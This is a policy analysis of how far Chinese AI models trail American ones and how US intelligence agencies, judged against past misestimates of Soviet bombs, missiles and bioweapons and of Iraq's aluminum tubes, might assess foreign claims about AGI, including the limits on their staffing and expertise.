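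The number of months therefore depends on how fast the Americans were improving. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capabilities rose by about 0.35 units a year on their scale until April 2024 and by about 0.69 afterward. A model 0.2 units behind would be almost seven months behind at the earlier pace and three and a half months behind at the later one. The lag also doesn't predict how long China will take to reach the current American level, since China may improve faster or slower than the Americans did. The Stanford figure of 2.7 percent isn't a measure of time, so it can't confirm or contradict an estimate in months.

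The gap also depends on when it is measured. Labs improve in steps, so the gap shrinks when a strong Chinese model comes out and then grows until the next one. An average over three years doesn't show these changes, while a single test just after a Chinese release may understate the usual gap. Epoch's figure of four months measures a different gap, the one between open-weight and closed models regardless of country.

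Two fair measurements of the same model can give very different results, as they did for Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the model ranked third on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and that on the 35 tests Moonshot published, it beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12. But when UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never ran arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so in 20 cases on average.

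The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap, which would fit the finding that imitation helps most on tasks the copied examples cover. Moonshot also may not have tried very hard to train K3 for hacking. K3's overall cyber rating is based on that one set of 41 tasks, so it is more certain that K3 trails than by how much.

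A model that trails the frontier can still do serious damage. K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. CNAS argues that the government should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, not by how many months they are behind. This seems right for an official worried about cyberattacks, but someone asking whether China will reach AGI first does need to know how far behind they are. CNAS also complained in June 2026 that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months after the models' release, and called for assessments within 72 hours.

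### The House report of November 2026

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models in November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. They examined records from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and received classified briefings. They found that American companies widely use Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as frontier models. They also concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models. The NSA and other agencies had said something similar in their September advisory on distillation.

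The chairmen wrote that the assumption that Chinese models remain "safely six months behind" no longer holds in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Their main example is a new open-weight model from Zhipu. In September 2026 an American AI developer reported that the model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier.

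Five months is close to six, and it falls within UK AISI's range of four to seven. The example therefore challenges the word "safely" more than the estimate of the lag. If a lab withholds a model because it is dangerous, and anyone can download a similar one five months later, the delay gives defenders only a little time to fix their systems.

Zhipu's result would also be a surprisingly large jump. On the test of browser flaws, CAISI gave Mythos Preview a score of 57 percent in July, while Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.2, scored 21 percent. The chairmen do not name the developer that made the comparison, which may compete with Zhipu. They also cite a narrower finding by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, that the new model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. That finding would be true whether the model nearly matched Mythos Preview or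 only slightly beat Kimi K3.

The report has a classified annex, which may have given the committees evidence from the intelligence agencies that would settle such points. The annex may instead deal with something else, such as Zhipu's links to the Chinese military.

### Models that nobody outside can test

All these estimates compare models that labs have released or at least shown to testers. None covers the models that Chinese labs keep private, and the public estimates also leave out most of what American labs keep private. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

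Anthropic and OpenAI have recently published some figures on their unreleased models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the last scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. OpenAI's charts include one unreleased model from November. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing such figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Chinese intelligence officers can now read these figures, whereas the CIA or NSA would have to steal the same figures from a Chinese lab that doesn't publish them.

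Unreleased models can make the real gap between American and Chinese AI larger or smaller than public tests suggest. Suppose the best public Chinese model is six months behind the best public American one, and American labs' private models are three months ahead of their public ones. If Chinese labs' private models are one month ahead of their public ones, then at a steady pace of progress the real gap is 6 + 3 − 1 = 8 months. If they are five months ahead, the real gap is only four months. Public tests would show a six-month gap in both cases.

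For now, the models Chinese labs release are probably close to the best they have. The labs have gained customers and prestige by releasing strong models quickly, and a company with fewer chips has less capacity to run a second, better model in private. But a lab that believed it was close to AGI would have much more reason to hide its progress, so tests of its public models would be least reliable in the situation that worries policymakers most. The agencies might notice that the lab had stopped releasing models, but it could also have stopped because it was short of chips or because its last training run had failed.

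According to the House committees, the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. If it did, CAISI and Epoch AI would have only older Chinese models to test, and US intelligence agencies would have to depend more on intercepted messages and human sources.

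## How well have US agencies judged rivals' technology before?

US agencies have badly misjudged rivals' technology several times, sometimes overestimating it and sometimes underestimating it. They expected the first Soviet atomic bomb almost four years later than it came, forecast many times more long-range Soviet missiles than existed, missed most of a huge Soviet biological weapons program, and in 2002 reported an Iraqi nuclear program that had ended in 1991. It is still secret how well they understood DeepSeek before its R1 model startled American officials and investors in January 2025.

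These cases can't show how often the agencies err, because people study failures far more than successes. For example, *The Future of Intelligence* (Immerman, Betts and colleagues, 2023) describes the political scientist Robert Jervis's influential postmortems of two intelligence failures, one over the fall of the Shah of Iran and the other over Iraq's weapons. The cases are better evidence of how technical estimates go wrong.

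### The Soviet atomic bomb, 1949

In October 1946 analysts at the Office of Reports and Estimates, soon part of the new CIA, expected a Soviet atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought the most likely date was mid-1953 and the earliest possible was mid-1950. The CIA historian Steury (2005) writes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that their projections had become "more precise but less accurate".

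On July 1, 1949, a committee of several agencies gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, and the CIA repeated that estimate on August 24. Soviet scientists tested a bomb five days later. On September 3 an American weather plane picked up radioactive debris over the North Pacific, and President Truman announced the test on September 23. CIA analysts were so cut off from the detection work that they issued another paper giving the mid-1953 date three days before the announcement, according to Burr (2009), who edited the declassified documents.

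The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the estimate of when the Soviets would have an atomic bomb was off by only "a few months". That is roughly true of the earliest possible date, but the most probable date was almost four years too late. Even the earliest date is a poor defense, because Hillenkoetter had told Truman that a bomb by mid-1950 was only "remotely possible", and the Soviets had one ten months before that. His memorandum is reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*.

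The analysts had based their estimate on the American project. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had at most a very small reactor, like the one American scientists had started in December 1942. They reasoned that if the Soviets then matched the American pace, the first Soviet bomb could come in January 1950 at the earliest. The United States had taken about 31 months to get from its first reactor to its first bomb test, which matches the time from June 1947 to January 1950.

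Steury considers American experience a poor guide because it didn't account for what the Soviets gained from spies, published documents, German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb could work. But the American pace matched the Soviet one fairly well. The first Soviet reactor started in December 1946, and the first bomb test followed 32 months later. The analysts put the starting point about six months too late, but their much larger mistake was to add more than three years for shortages they believed would hold the Soviets back.

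Analysts thought the Soviets' main shortage was uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly on ore that was at least 50 percent uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore that was only 1 or 2 percent. Analysts relied on prewar geological surveys and had no direct evidence of the deposits the Soviets were mining in the Urals.

US analysts had indirect evidence of Soviet uranium production. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year in total, and so much calcium of such purity had no use outside nuclear work. Another report included shipping papers for three rail cars bound for a Soviet uranium plant. Analysts calculated that this much calcium was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. They set that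 figure aside because a program of that size would need more ore than they thought the Soviets had. They could equally have concluded that their ore estimate was too low.

In a cover note on the July 1949 estimate, a U.S. State Department official reasoned similarly. The agencies had evidence that the Soviets had finished a plant for extracting plutonium, a bomb material that reactors make from uranium. The official suggested that the Soviets might have built it "before they had anything to extract", as the Americans had during the war. In fact, a Soviet reactor had been making plutonium since 1948. It used graphite, though the official reported "not even low grade rumors" that the Soviets had graphite of the necessary quality.

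These mistakes happened even though many of the CIA's atomic analysts were physicists and engineers from the wartime bomb project. Steury suggests that their background may have led them to trust geological data too much and reports from secret sources too little. They also doubted that the Soviets had gained anything from spying on the American project, though Burr writes that it had saved the Soviets a year or two.

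### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, in August 1957. Late that year, US Air Force intelligence expected the Soviets to have 500 ICBMs in 1960. They had deployed two by the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

By 1960 the agencies disagreed so much that they described three alternative Soviet programs in a single estimate (U.S. State Department, *National Intelligence Estimate*). They warned that either of the two larger programs could threaten the main American bomber bases by the start of 1961. The three programs probably correspond to the three sets of forecasts in a May 1961 CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*.

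The agencies abandoned these forecasts in September 1961. The U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) contains their new estimate, a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force dissented.

| Who made the forecast | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch, 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
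| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| All agencies except the Air Force, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The CIA's forecast for 1961 was 6 to 15 times the September figure, which may itself have been too high. In a later estimate, published by the U.S. State Department, the agencies concluded that the Soviets had deployed their first type of ICBM on only four launchers.

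In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history, Bird and Bird blame US overestimates of Soviet ICBMs on Soviet secrecy and boasting, thin intelligence, biased analysis and the real success of Soviet missile tests. Analysts knew little about the missiles in the field, so they reasoned from what Soviet factories could produce and what they thought Soviet leaders wanted. By September 1961, photographs from the new Corona satellites gave the agencies good coverage of more than half the territory where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs, and many suspected sites turned out to be empty.

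The forecasts were reasonable estimates of what the Soviets could have built, but they misjudged what Soviet leaders would choose to build. The agencies now believed that around 1958 those leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model. Meanwhile, the Soviets were building a large force of medium-range missiles, mostly within reach of Europe. The agencies had counted those launchers about right, at 250 to 300, but had underestimated how many the Soviets eventually wanted. American analysts may have assumed that a rival would put most of its effort into the weapon that threatened America.

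Some people in the agencies had been closer to the truth. In April 1960 a small interagency group reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only working Soviet ICBM site. More than a year later, the official estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers. It was September 6, 1961, before a memorandum in the U.S. State Department's collection called this "probably too high". The Air Force consistently gave the highest numbers. It ran the American bombers and most of the long-range missiles, so it had the most to gain from a large Soviet threat. Its analysts may have believed their numbers, but a reader in 1960 had good reason to discount them.

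The United States had led all along, so the agencies' error about Soviet missiles misled Americans about which side was ahead. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concludes that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. That conclusion is convenient for the CIA, though Soviet boasts and American election campaigns certainly contributed too.

### Soviet biological weapons, 1972 to 1992

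In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons. At about the same time, its leaders began a new program to make these weapons deadlier through genetic engineering (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that five military sites worked on the weapons, as did nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover. Many of these institutes and factories were part of Biopreparat, a supposed pharmaceutical enterprise. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the effort by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind.

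American agencies suspected part of this. The U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* traced a probable anthrax outbreak in 1979 to an accident at a military facility. The CIA's *New Directions in Soviet BCW Agent Development and Their Implications*, a special estimate completed in February 1984, covered new Soviet biological and chemical warfare agents. In a declassified assessment from the 1980s, released by the CIA, analysts thought prototypes might already be available but could not firmly connect them to the tests they had observed.

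US agencies missed the size of the Soviet biological weapons program and most of its civilian half. They learned about both from two senior Biopreparat scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, who defected in 1992. The error is hard to quantify, but the agencies badly misjudged how much the Soviet program could do, because they had found the military laboratories and overlooked dozens of civilian ones.

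Slides from a 2013 book presentation at the University of Maryland explain how the cover worked. Outsiders were told that an institute did civilian research, and about 15 percent of its work was civilian. Many employees were told that the secret part was for defense against biological attack. Only a few had clearance to know it was for weapons. At Vector, the main virus institute, 30 of 4,200 staff had that clearance, so a spy who recruited a random employee would have had less than a 1 percent chance of reaching someone who had it. More people may have guessed. Igor Domaradski, a scientist who helped run the research, thought even a novice would have understood its purpose.

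*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network, 2010) describes internal documents showing that Soviet leaders kept up the deception even after Pasechnik had told Britain about the biological weapons program. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program in 1992.

Secrecy was only one reason US agencies misjudged the Soviet biological weapons program. The WMD Commission's *The Changing Proliferation Threat and the Intelligence Response* says many American officials doubted that any state would use biological weapons against a country that could retaliate with nuclear ones. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and Americans who considered them useless may have found it hard to believe that the Soviets were investing so heavily in them. Giving them up also left the agencies with less expertise. The commission observed that analysts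 could ask thousands of Americans who did nuclear work about a foreign nuclear program, but had no working makers of biological weapons to consult.

The agencies have also overestimated rivals. In a 1980s estimate released by the CIA, they treated it as established that the Soviets had supplied toxins for use in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. According to the University of Maryland slides, the Soviet program never produced the fungal toxins in question. Some scientists later traced many of the "yellow rain" deposits in Southeast Asia, which had been taken as evidence of the toxins, to bee droppings.

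Defectors can correct old errors but also introduce new ones. Alibek described plans to put biological agents on a large ICBM, the SS-18, but US intelligence agencies do not believe that such a weapon existed. According to the slides, every agent the Soviets stockpiled was an older type without genetic modification, and the new ones were ready only by 1990. An analyst who switched from ignoring the program to believing every claim about it would have overestimated the weapons the Soviets had.

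### The Iraqi aluminum tubes, 2002

In November 1990 the agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been much closer to one than almost anyone expected. Analysts' fear of underestimating Iraq again helped lead them to overestimate its weapons programs later.

In March 2001, US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. CIA analysts believed the tubes were for centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. The Energy Department, which had the government's main centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were more likely to be casings for small artillery rockets.

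The CIA's view prevailed in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, in which most agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and would probably have a weapon within the decade. American investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found that it had not tried to restart the program since 1991. They concluded that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets.

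The WMD Commission, a presidential panel, examined the intelligence failure over Iraq's aluminum tubes in detail in its *Case Study*. It found that the question about the tubes was mainly technical and that the critical facts were "known or knowable" before the war.

| Clue | How the CIA and DIA read it | Evidence against that reading |
|---|---|---|
| the type of aluminum | it suggested a nuclear purpose | Iraq had declared in 1996 that it used the same alloy in rockets, and 14 other countries had too |
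| the price, up to $17.50 a tube | Iraq was paying extra for something important | an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less exact tube |
| the demand for very exact dimensions | rockets did not need such precision | Iraq's earlier centrifuges had needed even more, and inexperienced engineers often ask for too much |
| Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets | it was a cover story | the tubes had exactly the dimensions of Iraq's existing 81-millimeter rocket |

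The number of tubes should also have raised doubts. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that centrifuges made from these tubes would work, but so poorly that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 of them to make one bomb a year. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country secretly pursuing a bomb had ever run that many. An army that fires rockets in salvos could easily use that many tubes as rocket casings.

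The centrifuge experts lost the argument partly because other specialists contradicted them. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, said it was "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. The center's opinion made the CIA more confident. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the CIA refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

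At the meeting to settle the text, the NSA and the agency that analyzes satellite images sided with the CIA and DIA. Only the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the tubes. Expertise in intercepting messages or studying photographs gives an agency no special insight into centrifuges, so a president who counted agencies would have given too little weight to the Energy Department, which knew the most about them.

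The Energy Department's expertise also had limits. The department was right about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, because of other purchases and activities. Only the State Department's bureau rejected both claims. Like nearly everyone else, the Energy Department's analysts assumed from the start that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb and was hiding his efforts to get one.

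The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysis. It blamed that shared belief, which had become so strong that analysts treated even contrary evidence as proof of Iraqi deception. The commission said they had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved". The agencies could not have ruled out an Iraqi program, but they could have told policymakers how little evidence they had.

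### DeepSeek, January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and claimed that it beat OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on several tests. No intelligence estimate of DeepSeek from before that date is public, so outsiders can't tell whether the agencies misjudged the company.

The little that is known about the government's awareness of DeepSeek comes from the Pentagon, where some employees had used the company's chatbot as early as the fall of 2024, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*. So a few people in the national security agencies knew of the company and were curious about it, but this doesn't show that any analyst had assessed what its next model might do.

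There had been public signs since 2023, when DeepSeek was founded. Chinese media had reported that the company was pursuing AGI and had rented a large office. Its home city, Hangzhou, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year toward computing costs. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek several times. In May 2024 the company released its V2 model at prices so low that larger Chinese companies cut their own. It previewed R1 that November and published a detailed paper on V3 in December.

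The early signs look more significant now than they would have at the time. Many Chinese startups had ambitious founders, new offices and help from a city government, so an analyst would have had a long list to follow. The November preview was much stronger evidence, because anyone could try a Chinese model that reasoned in the same way as o1. It is therefore more reasonable to ask whether the agencies explained the preview's significance to policymakers over the next two months than whether they should have picked out DeepSeek in 2023.

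Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The Cipher Brief article infers that the agencies had not given proper warning. This is plausible, and it fits the later admission by the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, that the agencies had paid too little attention to technology. But the warning may have been in a report that the officials had not read. R1 came out on the day of Trump's inauguration, as one White House team replaced another. Some officials may also have been surprised by the low reported cost or the fall in chip stocks rather than by the model itself.

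Only classified reports from before January 20 could settle the matter, and officials who had read them could not freely describe them in public, so outsiders may have to wait a long time. Burr writes that in 2008, 59 years after the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA withheld much of what the National Security Archive had requested about intelligence work on the test.

American AI companies were surprised too, although they understood the technology better than any intelligence agency. OpenAI had told senior officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according to a digest of its own reporting that The Washington Times (2025) prepared with AI. That estimate was about right if measured from OpenAI's preview of o1, which came a little over four months before R1, but roughly three times too long if measured from the full version, which came less than seven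 weeks before. By the time R1 appeared, OpenAI had also announced a stronger model, o3, so its real lead was larger than a comparison of released products suggests.

### What the errors have in common

Because the agencies have both underestimated and overestimated rivals, officials can't correct their estimates by always assuming that a rival is further along. That assumption would have helped in 1949 but would have worsened the overestimate behind the missile gap. Iraq shows how one error can lead to the other, and the DeepSeek surprise could have a similar effect. An analyst embarrassed by R1 may be too ready to believe the next Chinese lab that reports a breakthrough.

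A shortage of specialists explains only some of the agencies' errors. It clearly hurt the work on biological weapons. But physicists misjudged the Soviet bomb, and in 2002 most agencies rejected the advice of the government's excellent centrifuge experts. Specialists help most when their agency lets them challenge its main assumption and when everyone knows which questions they are qualified to answer.

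Analysts have also tended to expect rivals to follow America's path. They doubted that the Soviets could manage with poor uranium ore, expected them to concentrate on missiles that could reach the United States, and may have underrated biological weapons because the United States had given them up. Iraq is a partial exception, since the Energy Department expected a modern centrifuge design while the CIA argued that Iraq would build whatever it could. The CIA's argument was sensible in general, but it was wrong about the aluminum tubes. In AI, the equivalent mistake would be to assume that a Chinese lab needs as many chips as an American one, or that it wants to build AGI because American labs do.

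### Where AI differs

The US government ran its own atomic bomb project, so analysts studying the Soviet one could draw on American scientists and records. Private companies lead in AI, so the agencies have to ask them how far ahead America is. A company may answer honestly and still be wrong, as OpenAI arguably was, and it also has reasons to describe its lead in a way that helps it with regulators or investors. The Cipher Brief article says analysts consult American companies too little because of the bureaucratic hurdles to talking with them. It recommends an annual net assessment of important technologies that draws on private expertise.

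But the agencies can download many Chinese models and test them. Satellites made a similar change in 1961, when analysts could look for missiles instead of inferring them from factory capacity. Much of the other evidence is also public. The political scientist Amy Zegart, who contributed to Immerman and colleagues' collection, wants a separate agency for intelligence from open sources. Such an agency might have noticed DeepSeek earlier, but it would still have had to persuade busy officials that the company mattered.

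Forecasts about AI can also be checked quickly. Belief in the missile gap lasted about four years before photographs disproved it, whereas a forecast that a Chinese lab will match a given American model within six months can be settled in six months. If analysts wrote down such forecasts with probabilities and checked them afterward, they could learn within a year or two whether they tend to guess too high or too low. The CIA's atomic analysts couldn't do this, because only the first Soviet bomb could test their main forecast.

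These advantages mostly disappear when a lab keeps its best model private. The United States learned of the Soviet bomb test within weeks because the test left radioactive dust that an airplane could collect. A lab that secretly built AGI might leave no similar physical evidence.

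## Do the agencies have the technical depth to judge claims about AGI?

US intelligence agencies can probably test a foreign AI model competently once they have a copy. Judging a secret report that a foreign lab is close to AGI would be much harder, and they probably couldn't do it reliably without help from American AI companies, which employ most of the people who know how to build frontier models. The agencies do not publish how many AI specialists they have, so the evidence is indirect and comes mainly from pay scales, staff cuts, the tasks presidents have assigned and the complaints of former officials.

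### A test case

Suppose a source reports that a Chinese lab "has automated most of its AI research". A president would want to know whether this was true, because the lab might then improve its models much faster than before. The lab wouldn't necessarily have AGI, since a system could be excellent at AI research and poor at other kinds of mental work. To assess the report, an analyst would have to break it into questions they could answer with evidence.

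| What the analyst has to establish | How the report could mislead | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the AI does | "most" could refer to writing code, running experiments or choosing what to study | how a frontier lab divides up its work |
| How the lab measured this | lines of code, hours saved and speed of progress give very different figures | experimental design, and experience with AI research agents |
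| How much compute it takes | the system may work but cost too much to use on more than a few projects | chips, and the cost of running models |
| How it compares with American models | American labs may have done the same months ago | what American companies' unreleased models can do |
| How likely deception is | the lab may want investment, the source may want money, or Chinese counterintelligence may have planted the story | the source's record, and Chinese politics and business |

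The agencies have decades of practice at deciding whether a source is lying, but they need people who have worked on large AI systems to answer the other questions about a claim of AGI.

Someone without that experience could badly misread the word "most". Suppose a typical project takes the lab 100 days. Staff spend 60 of them designing experiments, writing code and studying results, and 40 waiting for experiments to run. If AI does 90 percent of the staff's work almost instantly, the project takes 6 + 40 = 46 days. The lab can truthfully say it has automated nine-tenths of its researchers' work, yet its research goes only about 2.2 times as fast, when an analyst might have expected ten times. The real gain could be larger if the AI designed experiments that needed less computing, or smaller if the lab had so few chips that experiments waited weeks for their turn.

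The lab's own staff may not know how much AI has helped them. In 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date. The trial still shows that an honest, well-placed source could pass on a figure that is badly wrong.

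The comparison with American labs also affects how believable the report is. Suppose a source like this one would pass on such a claim 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. An analyst who thinks no American lab has come near automating its research might start with a 5 percent chance that a Chinese lab has done it. The report should raise that to about 17 percent, which is "very unlikely" in the agencies' vocabulary. An analyst who knows that an American lab did it six months ago might start at 30 percent, and the same report should raise that to about 63 percent, or "likely". Both analysts have reasoned correctly from the same secret report, and they disagree only because one of them knows more about American companies.

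### Recruitment, pay and clearances

The agencies compete with very rich employers for AI researchers. Most federal salaries are capped at about $197,000 a year. Frontier labs commonly offer research staff over $300,000, plus shares that may be worth far more. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Congress has let the intelligence agencies pay scientists and engineers above the normal scale, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

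Some good researchers would accept lower pay for work they considered important, but they would have to wait for a security clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets most federal employees, took about eight months on average to process top secret clearances in late 2024, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. The CIA and NSA do their own vetting and don't publish how long it takes. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was also eight months behind the American frontier, so a Chinese lab might match a new American model in roughly the time it takes to clear a researcher.

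Intelligence jobs generally require US citizenship, which rules out many of the most suitable people. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37 percent in the United States. The researchers educated in China are the best able to tell whether a rumor from a lab in Hangzhou or Beijing makes sense. Some have since become US citizens, but having close relatives in China can make it harder for them to get a clearance.

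The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age* as a memo for the incoming Trump administration. The memo criticizes the agencies for putting too much of their recruiting effort into weeding candidates out. It calls for faster clearances for technical applicants and higher pay grades where the rules allow them. It also says many young engineers will leave for private companies, and suggests keeping their clearances active so they can return as consultants. Bringing engineers back this way is probably more realistic than matching the labs' salaries.

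In Stanford HAI's *The Moment of Reckoning* (2021), Amy Zegart wrote that the agencies had to make it much easier to attract people who could understand other countries' technology. The agencies have not published figures that would show whether they have improved since then. After the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Cara Labrador of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed the plan's proposal to inventory the Pentagon's AI workforce and wanted the intelligence community to do the same.

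The agencies may need only a few dozen excellent specialists to assess the handful of Chinese labs near the frontier. Britain gave the forerunner of its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, and the institute hired senior researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A government can therefore recruit such people if it offers them interesting work and good access to models, and lets them start fairly quickly.

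### The missing American baseline

Even excellent specialists could not finish the test case without knowing how far American labs had automated their own research. Trump's June 2026 executive order allows up to 30 days of early access to a model, but only if the company agrees, and it may not cover models used only in-house. Those models matter most here because a lab would probably use its best system for its own research before selling it.

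Access to a model also doesn't show what a company does with it. In 30 days, government testers could learn how well the model writes code or designs experiments. They would still have to ask the company how much of its research the model does and whether this has sped research up. Oscar Delaney of IAPS noted in 2025 that the Action Plan had much more about monitoring foreign AI than about transparency from American developers. Delaney was mainly concerned about risks from companies' internal models, but the lack of information about American developers also makes foreign labs harder to judge.

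Law and custom discourage analysts from seeking information about American AI companies. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence since 1981, restricts the collection of information about US persons, including most American companies. Agencies can use what a company gives them willingly, but companies may fear that their secrets will reach regulators or competitors, and analysts may see no benefit in asking. Analysts' training and sources mostly concern foreigners, and a finding that America is losing its lead can look like criticism of the president's policy.

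From 1973, the Pentagon's small Office of Net Assessment compared American and foreign strength, which intelligence analysts tend to avoid doing. It mostly studied long-term military competition, so it wouldn't have settled a claim about one AI lab. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its closure and asked for a plan to rebuild it around the department's current priorities.

American companies now publish more about themselves, and an analyst could build a rough baseline from their test results and public statements. That baseline would be good enough to judge a Chinese model on sale, but much less reliable for judging a claim about secret research, because the published figures don't show how a company's staff spend their time.

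### What has happened to ODNI since 2025

ODNI would normally coordinate a judgment that needed the CIA's sources, the NSA's intercepts and the Energy Department's scientists, but it has shrunk rapidly. According to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025), its staff fell from nearly 2,000 in February 2025 to about 1,500 by mid-August. It had about 1,300 employees when Gabbard left in June 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) reported that it was little more than half its original size by late July.

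On July 28, hours before the Senate voted on Clayton, acting director Bill Pulte announced a fifth and "near final" round of dismissals but did not say how many people would go (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). He described a staff reduction of about 30 percent "from weeks ago". If the starting number was 1,300, about 900 people would have remained. But according to *Estimating the estimators*, Griffin's essay on the National Intelligence Council, the New York Times doubted that all these cuts had taken place.

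Most of ODNI's employees worked on things other than AI, so total staff numbers are a poor guide to AI expertise. The parts that would have a role in the test case are a better guide.

| Part of ODNI | What has changed | Likely effect on judging foreign AI |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council | about 20 people left, including senior officers for China | slower and weaker joint estimates |
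| Strategic Futures Group | Gabbard abolished it | no dedicated team for long-range forecasts |
| IARPA, which funds research for the agencies | Gabbard told it to concentrate on near-term problems | less work on methods that take years to develop |
| Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technologies | it survives, with a larger role in economic policy | unclear |

The losses at the National Intelligence Council are probably the most serious. Its national intelligence officers are the government's most senior experts on their subjects and combine the agencies' competing views into a single estimate. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026) reported that senior officers responsible for Russia, China and Europe were among those who had left or lost their posts. Will Ruger, who effectively led the council, went on administrative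 leave. The reports do not mention the council's technology specialists, who may have stayed.

The country has lost less expertise than one might infer from ODNI's staff numbers. Many of those who left were on loan from the CIA and other agencies and went back to them. A China analyst who returned to the CIA can still study Chinese labs, and may have better access to raw reports there. Some former officials also think ODNI was too large, including John Sipher, who spent 28 years at the CIA and has argued for dismantling ODNI. But someone still has to bring the agencies' experts together when they disagree, and that has become harder.

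Clayton has been trying to rebuild. NBC News, as quoted by Political Wire, reported in November that he was asking some people to come back, mainly those ODNI had returned to their home agencies. Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA* (2026) reported later that month that he was struggling to find analysts because the CIA was reluctant to lend staff to the NIC, and that bad relations between the CIA and ODNI were still disrupting strategic analysis for the White House and Congress. If so, the council could be short of experts even though the CIA has plenty.

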